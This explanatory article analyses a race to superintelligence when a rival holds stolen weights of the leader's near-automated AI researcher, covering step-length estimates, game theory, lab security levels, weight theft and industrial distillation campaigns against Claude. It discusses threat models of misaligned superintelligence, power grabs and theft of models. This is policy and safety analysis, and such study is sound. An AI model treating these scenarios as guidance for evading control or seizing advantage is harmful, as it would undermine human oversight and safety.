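# Racing to superintelligence when the leader's AI can be stolen: step lengths, uncertainty and mutual fear

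## What is the scenario, and what does it assume?

In a race to superintelligence, AI developers, or the states behind them, compete to be the first to build an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work. The usual worry is that a developer who fears coming second may skip safety tests. The race changes if the leading developer already has an AI that does most AI research by itself and a rival has obtained a copy of it.

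### Weights, computing power and AI that does AI research

A current AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to any input. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the responses are good. For a leading model, this takes months and a great many specialised chips, but copying the finished weights is much easier. Whoever has a copy can run the model and train it further without its developer's consent.

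Some developers let anyone download their models' weights for free. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* compares these models to open-source software and points out that releasing them this way leaves no one in a position to screen users, which might have kept criminals out. Other developers keep the weights on their own machines, so a rival who wants them has to steal them.

A thief who steals a model's weights does not get the leader's chips. Developers use computing power ("compute") to train models, to run smaller experiments that show which training methods work, and to run the finished model. Running the model matters much more once it can do research, because more chips then allow more copies of it to work at the same time.

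A near-automated AI researcher is an AI system that can do about 90% of the tasks in AI research and development. It matters because better AI does better research, which in turn yields better AI. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether this feedback loop could speed up research by more than the loss of easy discoveries slows it down. If it can, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create far more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed stock of chips. Forethought expects two obstacles to slow progress: fixed compute limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new generation could take months. But it finds plausible ways around both, since better algorithms have in the past reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need.

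That result applies to full automation, and 90% automation falls short of that. If the tasks left to humans make up a tenth of the work and take as long as before, research can speed up at most tenfold, however fast the AI is. At 99% automation, the limit would be a hundredfold.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers whose safety policies already treat AI of this kind as a danger in its own right. Google DeepMind describes the risk as the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". This covers both dangers in the scenario, with one side hurrying towards the next model and the other having the means to build it too.

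### Two steps from the end

Trevor Levin (tlevin online), who works on AI governance and policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, sketched this scenario in an online discussion about protecting strong models from theft. Levin presented it as something that did not seem crazy, which is a weaker claim than a forecast.

The two sides, X and Y, may each be a company or a country. X has a near-automated AI researcher, which Levin first said could do 99% of the tasks, then amended to 90%. With X's compute at full speed, this model can train a significantly better one in 4 months, and the better one can train a basically superintelligent one in another 4. Y has the weights of X's current model, legally or illegally, and X knows it. Y has a fifth of X's compute. Levin assumes that the time for each step is inversely proportional to compute, so Y needs 20 months per step.

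Neither side knows these durations. Levin describes their beliefs with 80% intervals, which are ranges that someone thinks have an 80% chance of containing the true value. On the usual reading, the remaining 20% is split equally between values below the range and values above it.

| | Central figure | That side's own 80% interval | The rival's 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step by X | 4 months | 2 to 8 months | 1 to 16 months |
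| One step by Y, with the weights | 20 months | 10 to 40 months | 5 to 80 months |

The intervals are set so that each side thinks its estimates may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction for itself, and by a factor of four for the other side.

On the central figures, X reaches superintelligence after 8 months and Y after 40, so there is barely a race. All the fear comes from the ends of the intervals, because X cannot rule out that Y is four times as fast as it looks, and Y cannot rule out that X is four times as slow as it looks. Levin concludes that both sides find it easily possible for Y to win. "Easily" may be a little strong, since Y's chance is roughly one in ten if the two sides' speeds are independent, but that is a lot with so much at stake.

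Levin's figures for the time to superintelligence contain a slip, because they cover one step and each side has two to go. Levin writes that X expects Y to have superintelligence in 5 to 80 months, and that Y expects X to have it in 1 to 16. If each side's second step takes as long as its first, the full ranges are 10 to 160 months for Y and 2 to 32 for X. The correction doesn't change the odds of who arrives first, because it doubles both sides' times and the order depends only on their ratio. But it does lengthen the timeline, which affects how much safety work X has time to do.

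Once superintelligence is in sight, each side becomes very scared of the other getting it first. If X and Y are countries, their leaders fear that the winner would undermine nuclear deterrence, upend the loser's political system and more or less take over. They consider losing better than human extinction, though maybe not by much, and winning far better than either. On a scale where extinction is 0 and winning is 100, losing might be 10 or 20 (the numbers are only an illustration; Levin gives none). If X and Y are companies, the fear is much less intense, but a chief executive would still much rather get there before an arch-rival.

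Extinction is on the list because a superintelligence might be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend, and humans might then be unable to stop it. Alignment research is meant to prevent this, but it uses compute and time that could have gone into the next step. Finally, the scenario assumes that X and Y have no reliable way to check each other's promises. For example, Y could not be sure that X was keeping a promise to spend half its compute on safety testing and alignment.

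### The same race without the theft

Levin estimates that without the weights, Y would need 18 months to build a similar model, with an 80% interval of 12 to 24 months. Y could begin the two steps only after that.

X plans for the bad case. It adds the early end of Y's catching-up time, 12 months, to the early end of Y's remaining time, 5 months, so it can be confident of having 17 months before Y arrives. If Y has the weights, X can be confident of only 5 months. Allowing for both of Y's steps raises these figures to 22 and 10 months. Either way, the theft shortens the time X can count on by 12 months. Adding two early ends is cautious, since Y would have to be lucky both times to arrive that soon.

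Levin says X could put more than half its compute into alignment and safety, and the figures support this. X needs 8 months at full speed. If speed is proportional to compute, X can finish within 17 months on 8/17 of its chips, which leaves 53% of them for safety. In 5 months it cannot finish even with every chip. On the corrected calendar, the shares left for safety are 64% without the theft and 20% with it, so the theft removes most, but not all, of the compute available for safety.

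These shares depend heavily on the length of X's steps. If each step takes 8 months, the top of X's interval, X needs 16 months at full speed, so a 17-month lead leaves 6% of its compute for safety.

Besides gaining compute, X would have 17 months to talk to Y instead of 5. In that time the two might work out ways to verify each other's conduct and credible arrangements for sharing the benefits and power of superintelligence. Such talks take calendar time, and extra chips do little to speed them up. Levin adds that if transparency rules let the world learn of X's progress more or less as it happened, X would come under enormous pressure to use the time this way. Levin is much more worried about an X working in secret, which might use its lead to grab power instead.

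### What the scenario takes for granted

The argument rests on four assumptions, besides the one that speed is proportional to compute.

The scenario has only two players. With a third developer close behind, X could gain little from an understanding with Y alone. Followers could also profit from a leader's work without stealing it. *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and takes the lead without paying to develop the previous two models. Any number of followers could try this at once, as long as they can use the leader's best model and the leader cannot stop them from building a competitor with it.

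The scenario assumes that the prize is decisive, meaning that whoever gets superintelligence first gains a lasting advantage over the other. *Could Internal Model Transparency Tame the AI Race* makes a similar claim about companies, that the first to automate AI research can pull far ahead, which forces its competitors to race. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that people who favor racing out of self-interest underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain, and neglect the alternatives. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches humans in all areas.) If they are right, X and Y would be making a mistake by racing, but the scenario would still hold, because it requires only that the people in charge believe the prize is decisive.

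The scenario assumes that X knows about the theft. If it didn't, it would plan for 17 months when it had only 5, and would continue its safety work, perhaps until Y overtook it. If X wrongly suspected a theft, it would give up safety work unnecessarily. What each side can find out therefore matters as much as what it has. One participant in the same discussion guessed that the most stable arrangement would let major nations use each other's models.

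Finally, neither side can verify the other's promises. *Could Internal Model Transparency Tame the AI Race* describes a similar situation today, in which the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace progress across all the leading developers. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, which is meant to support a deal between the United States and China that works without trust, suggests what such tools would have to reveal. It covers who may see the algorithmic secrets, who gets real-time access to the data centres, who hears about experiments and training runs, and after how long a delay. An outsider who could count X's chips but knew nothing of its training runs could not tell whether X was using half of those chips for safety work.

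Levin also says when the argument is weaker. If misalignment is unlikely, the greater danger may be people using AI to seize power, within a country or by invading another one. One might then want more projects at this level, so that no single one dominates, and a rival having a copy looks less alarming. The same is true if being somewhat ahead gives no great advantage in attack. Theft also matters less if going from a near-automated AI researcher to an AI that could cause a global catastrophe takes an enormous amount of compute, because the weights alone are then of limited use to a side with few chips.

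### Equilibrium and two dilemmas

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe the position of X and Y compactly. Suppose each side can either rush or be careful, which means giving safety work the time it needs. The tables use invented numbers. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to X, and the second is its value to Y.

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. The race without theft might look like this:

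| | Y is careful | Y rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **X is careful** | 10, 4 | 9, 3 |
| **X rushes** | 6, 2 | 5, 1 |

X is so far ahead that rushing adds danger and wins it nothing, so X does better by being careful whatever Y does. Y cannot catch up, and rushing only costs it something. The one equilibrium is for both to be careful. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, however, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. (The name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom can get a lighter sentence by betraying the other.)

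| | Y is careful | Y rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **X is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **X rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Y is careful, X gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If Y rushes, X gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Rushing is better for X in both cases, and the same holds for Y, so both rush and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both were careful. Trust does not help, because X would rush even if it were certain that Y would be careful.

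In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt or an assurance game, the best outcome for each side is that both are careful:

| | Y is careful | Y rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **X is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **X rushes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has two equilibria, one where both sides are careful and one where both rush. In each, neither side gains by changing its choice alone. X's better choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to Y being careful. Being careful is worth 4*p* to X on average, and rushing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so being careful is better when *p* is above one half. This threshold is higher if X has more to fear from losing. For example, if losing to a rival who rushes counts −4 for X instead of 0, the threshold rises to five sixths.

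Levin's scenario could be either dilemma, depending on whether X would rather win by rushing alone or have both sides take care. The more X dreads the rival's victory, the more reason it has to rush, and the closer the game is to a prisoner's dilemma. But a rushed superintelligence might kill everyone, including the winner, and that risk gives X a reason to prefer that both sides take care, which makes the game more like the other dilemma.

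## How long does the next capability step take?

In the 4 months that Levin gives X for a step, its researchers, human or AI, have to think of changes to the model, code them, test them in small experiments and then do the full training run. AI speeds up the thinking and the coding far more than the rest. (A follower with fewer chips also waits longer for the same experiments.)

### The ceiling on a single step

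Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step took 9 months of research and 3 months for the final training run when people did all the work. If AI makes 90% of the research tasks instant and people do the rest unaided, research goes ten times as fast, and the step shrinks from 12 months to 3.9, which happens to be close to Levin's figure. Going from 90% to 99% helps much less, because it only cuts the research from 27 days to about 3, and the training run still takes 3 months.

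Assuming that AI does its share of the tasks instantly is also generous. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks *s* times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use for programs that can run only partly in parallel. With *f* = 0.9 and *s* = 10, the factor is 5.3 and the step takes 4.7 months.

### The feedback from one step to the next

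After the first step, X has a better AI to research the second, but X has already made the easiest discoveries. Which effect is stronger depends on what Forethought calls *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software efficiency means a developer can reach the same capability with half the compute.

Each doubling of efficiency requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the previous doubling. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research also goes twice as fast after each doubling, because the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

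Suppose the last doubling took 4 months. At *r* = 2, the next needs 1.41 times as much research and takes about 2.8 months. At *r* = 0.5, it needs four times as much and takes 8 months. At *r* = 1, the faster pace of research exactly offsets the extra research needed, so every doubling takes 4 months. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At *r* = 2, the formula implies that any number of doublings would take less than 14 months in total, which is impossible because software has limits and training runs take time.

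Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model the distance to those limits, the initial speed-up from automation, and the diminishing returns to adding researchers who work in parallel. In Forethought's summary, they give a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion (runaway progress through better software alone) would compress more than 3 years of progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than 10 years into that time. In a forum post on the paper, they call the model extremely basic and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

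A capability step may consist of several doublings, and then *r* matters much more. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use Epoch's data to estimate how scores relate to compute, which works out to about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that a doubling of software efficiency is worth the same. According to an Epoch AI data insight of September 2026, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a year of progress is about three doublings, which seems a fair reading of Levin's "significantly better" model.

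If the first step took 4 months, the formula gives these lengths for the second, in months:

| *r* | Step of one doubling | Step of three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

All this assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, doubling software efficiency less than doubles the speed of research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress keeps accelerating without extra chips or staff only if each point on the index adds at least 15% to research effort. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9%. Over 16 points of progress since February 2025, engineers at Anthropic went from no clear gain to reporting that AI made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point.

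At 9% a point, each doubling of efficiency speeds up research by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2. With *r* = 1, a 4-month step of three doublings would then be followed by one of about 10 months, which is outside Levin's interval. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would make the second step even longer. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, and a near-automated AI researcher should come much closer to the full feedback than the models behind that estimate.

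### Estimates of *r*, and the case that compute is the bottleneck

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *r* is about 1. When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, and they assume that both triple every year. They have little data on how developers divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI, so their figure for effort is uncertain. Their figure for efficiency may be even less certain, since the estimates they list range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If effort triples every year, *r* is 2.1 for a 10-fold annual gain in efficiency, 1.1 for a 3.5-fold gain, 0.8 for a 2.5-fold gain and 0.4 for a 1.5-fold gain.

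The two lowest estimates Cunningham and colleagues list come from a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for runs at the frontier. So some discoveries paid off mainly because developers were also scaling up their compute. If X's stock of chips stays fixed throughout the scenario, the lower figure may be more accurate. Cunningham and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the gap. Developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up, and with a fixed stock of chips they might have looked for different ones.

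Experiments need compute too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI researchers produce ten times as many ideas but have only enough compute to test as many as before, most of the ideas will have to wait. How far extra research labour can make up for missing experiments is unknown, and the one attempt Cunningham and colleagues cite to estimate it from past data was inconclusive.

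Faster code is one way to get more out of the same chips. Anthropic regularly tests internally how much each new model can speed up some training code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*, the result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A leader can't expect to repeat such gains on code that its engineers have already tuned because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. They expect AI to cause growth spurts of this kind, which stall when the parts of the work that AI doesn't improve become the bottleneck.

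### How well AI does AI research

A researcher with a fixed stock of chips can also choose better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended research tasks, including selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one high-end chip. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by any of the 24 human experts recruited for the study. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as this baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt.

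Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before that. If this carried over to a leader's own research, better experiments alone would double the value of X's experimental compute within one 4-month step. But the final results after all 40 hours, measured against the experts' results, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Much of the recent gain therefore consists of reaching a good result sooner, and building a significantly better model probably requires better results as well.

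The tasks were also easier to check than most frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried roughly halved, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. They also labelled 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature, but the human experts' submissions had none either.

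Compared with people, AI has looked weaker at larger budgets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and that the best models were cheaper than people only up to a budget of about $3,300. The models started from a record that volunteers had already improved many times, which makes this a hard test, and stronger models have come out since.

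How people set up the AI also matters. In *Import AI 468*, Clark reports on PostTrainBench, which tests how far an AI can improve an existing model within 10 hours on one chip. Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% alone and 44.7% inside a research system built by the startup Intology. On a variant of the test that allowed more than 4,000 chip-hours, Intology's system reached 51.6% and beat the human baseline. The two versions of the test may not be exactly comparable, but 400 times as much compute apparently added about 7 points, while the better set-up added about 11.

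### How fast a leading developer is moving

The best evidence on a real leader is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen people. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the factor was 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

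Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't tell which method is best because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic's own staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with a twofold gain for the company under Amdahl's law. If staff work 12 times as fast on 55% of the work that progress requires and no faster on the rest, the company progresses about twice as fast.

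In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered the earlier fourfold figure very unlikely to be literally true. It would mean that AI was as useful as having every technical employee think, write, code and hold meetings at four times the normal speed.

Training dates give a rough check on Levin's 4 months. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three successive unreleased models in July, in August–September and in September–October 2026. The finish dates are about one to two months apart, but training runs can overlap, and a new model need not be a full step better than the last. Progress is also uneven. *Over eight months of progress in two* looks at the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. The rise in the index over that time converts to almost three doublings in the length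 of tasks a model can do, from about 12 hours to 87. These task lengths weren't measured directly, but a leader who predicted progress by extrapolating from the months before would have badly underestimated it.

METR directly measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled human needs to do it. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours, and forecasters often extrapolate from how fast time horizons have grown. The tasks are clear-cut enough for a program to mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

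Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is much messier than such tasks. From data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that AI handles far shorter tasks there than METR's trend suggests. At OpenAI, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this objection. It found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check the answers.

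AI is also weaker at judging its own results. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest human experts measured how much their results varied from run to run, then disregarded any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Deciding which results to trust seems like one of the tasks that would be left to people at 90% automation, and under Amdahl's law those tasks would limit the overall speed.

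### What forecasters expect, and how sure a leader can be

Small changes in these measurements move the forecasts a lot. The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, simulates the time from automated coding to superintelligence, and its results are very sensitive to how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced that one parameter with their own estimate and left the rest as Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had set them in August 2026. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. It also raised the chance that this skill alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last, from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that their trend continues and carries over to frontier research.

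They also put their result into the model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, progress in a fully automated laboratory would sustain itself over most of the plausible range for how much a better AI adds to research. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The length of X's second step therefore depends heavily on the last tasks left to people.

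Forecasts vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 on effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra chips. Experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Clark was answering a different question nine months later, so the gap between his forecast and the others may overstate how much they disagree.

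A key uncertainty is whether progress on checkable problems carries over to the rest of research. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in a narrow set of checkable skills than across the board. They add that a narrow system might still make a discovery that quickly broadens progress, such as a way for models to learn from much less data.

Insiders are also unsure how long the next step will take. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and it has little confidence in the conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected acceleration by a factor of only 1.15 to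 1.3 for the year.

Levin's 80% interval of 2 to 8 months therefore looks too narrow for a leader to hold today. For a three-doubling step that follows a 4-month one, the formula gives 2 to 8 months only if *r* is between 0.75 and 1.5. The frontier-scale and whole-system progress estimates alone imply values of *r* from 0.8 to 2.1. The leader's present speed is also uncertain. After eleven weeks with internal data, METR's plausible figures for Anthropic were 1.3 and 3. These differ by a factor of 2.3, while the ends of Levin's interval differ by a factor of only 4.

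A range of roughly 1.5 to 15 months would be easier to defend. The low end is close to the formula's result at *r* = 2, and the high end is somewhat above the 10 months implied by the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for recent models. X in the scenario would know more, because it would have watched its near-automated AI researcher at work. Once X had completed a full step with it, a range of 2 to 8 months might be reasonable. Until then, a leader would be nearly as uncertain about its own next step as its rival, whose interval Levin assumes to be 1 to 16 months.

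## What can be stolen, and how much does it help the rival?

In Levin's scenario, Y starts with a copy of X's weights. A rival could also take the research secrets used to build the model, or collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. These three methods give a rival quite different things, and the victim is more likely to notice some than others.

### Weights, secrets and answers

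*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) treats the weights as the product of everything that makes a leading model hard to build, including compute, data and better algorithms. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs. To run the stolen model, it needs only enough chips and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which it might be able to work out from the weights.

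A thief can learn little from the weights about how to train the next model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that they reveal the architecture but not much else, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model for the secrets. A reader objected that current models probably haven't seen such documents in training. But a near-automated AI researcher has to know its developer's code and methods to be useful. A thief who steals its weights gets that knowledge only if the developer trained the model on the code and methods, rather than just showing them to the model while it works.

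Banerjee thinks the most valuable model to steal is an unreleased one that speeds up AI research, because the thief can use it for its own research. Y has such a model in the scenario.

X's best chance of noticing the theft is while it happens. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and RAND expects that size to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor. Once the copying is finished, X may never find out. Banerjee points out that a developer could recognise its own model if a thief offered it to the public, for example by training the model beforehand to react to a secret phrase. But X couldn't try the phrase on a copy that the rival used only for its own research.

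Research secrets are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. Developers keep them in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. They help a rival train its own models, but the rival still has to find the compute. The victim may well not notice the theft, since the thief doesn't have to transfer a large file.

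Distillation transfers skill at whatever the rival asks about. Every request reaches the victim's servers, so the victim has a record of it, but has to tell the rival's requests apart from those of ordinary customers. The rival can distil only models it can query, so if X keeps its near-automated AI researcher for internal use, Y cannot distil it.

### How secure are the laboratories?

RAND's report defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer at each level could probably stop:

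| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or don't aim at a particular target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hacking services |
| 5 | Those services' top-priority operations |

Even level 5 is not guaranteed to stop such operations; the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" them. Two steps from superintelligence, X would surely be a top-priority target. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, which is not meant to stop a state.

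The companies' own claims are similar. Anthropic says it has implemented its ASL-3 security standard, which should protect its weights against most attackers, but not against the most capable states. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended about level 4 for AI that almost fully automates AI research, and about level 3 for systems slightly below that. At 90% automation, X's model would probably be in the second group, so a company that followed the recommendation would protect it against criminals and insiders, but not against Y if Y is a capable state.

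Outsiders largely have to take these levels on trust. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Moving up the scale is also slow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who set out five similar levels for research secrets, expect that stopping highly capable states could require isolated facilities, limits on travel and remote work, and years of preparation. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to get there. (Whether stronger security would make the race itself safer is a separate question.)

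Two reported incidents have shown security weaknesses without any known theft of model weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about its technology. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company announced its limited release. This access let them use the model, which is different from having a copy of it.

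Even if the weights were safe, internal messages like OpenAI's are among the places where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to find research secrets.

### The public record of theft

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, according to Alper's Reuters article *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The article covers letters that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, sent in autumn 2026 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked about every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights, and warned that a single theft of weights by China could wipe out the American lead in AI.

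By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The reports it cites concern a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak is known to have been a state operation. This short list is weak evidence that states have stolen nothing, because a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet, and a company that noticed the theft might keep quiet too.

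The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, while preparing to start an AI company in China. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. This information concerned compute, which a follower like Y lacks most, and included no weights. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, almost two years after the copying began.

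A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding meant the theft to help China's government or knew it would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a day short of 12 months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The case shows that an insider can carry out a lot of material over many months. It doesn't show how much the pages would have helped anyone, since Ding was still telling investors what could be built with them.

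### Distillation on an industrial scale

There is much more public evidence about distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. They mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so it could use the grades to train its own model by trial and error.

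Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A follower that distils can therefore keep up with each model the leader releases, whereas a stolen copy of the weights stays as it was on the day of the theft.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made broader accusations in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names the same three developers along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a significant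 amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens development, but they don't say by how many months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Distilled answers can't replace the bulk of training data, because there are too few of them. RAND cites a rumour that GPT-4 was already trained on more than 10 terabytes of data, which is trillions of tokens, so a few billion distilled tokens would be around a thousandth of that. They are more useful late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason, write code and use tools, and a small amount of good material has a large effect.

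China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless the next day, according to the translation in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It described distillation as common practice and complained of a double standard, saying that American companies also distil Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but also offered talks. The ministry spent much more of its reply defending distillation than denying that the six companies did it. The Foreign Ministry went further and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

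AP also quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." A follower that only imitates plausibly can't get ahead. But a company can combine distilled skills with its own discoveries, and a stolen AI that can do research can make new discoveries for whoever runs it.

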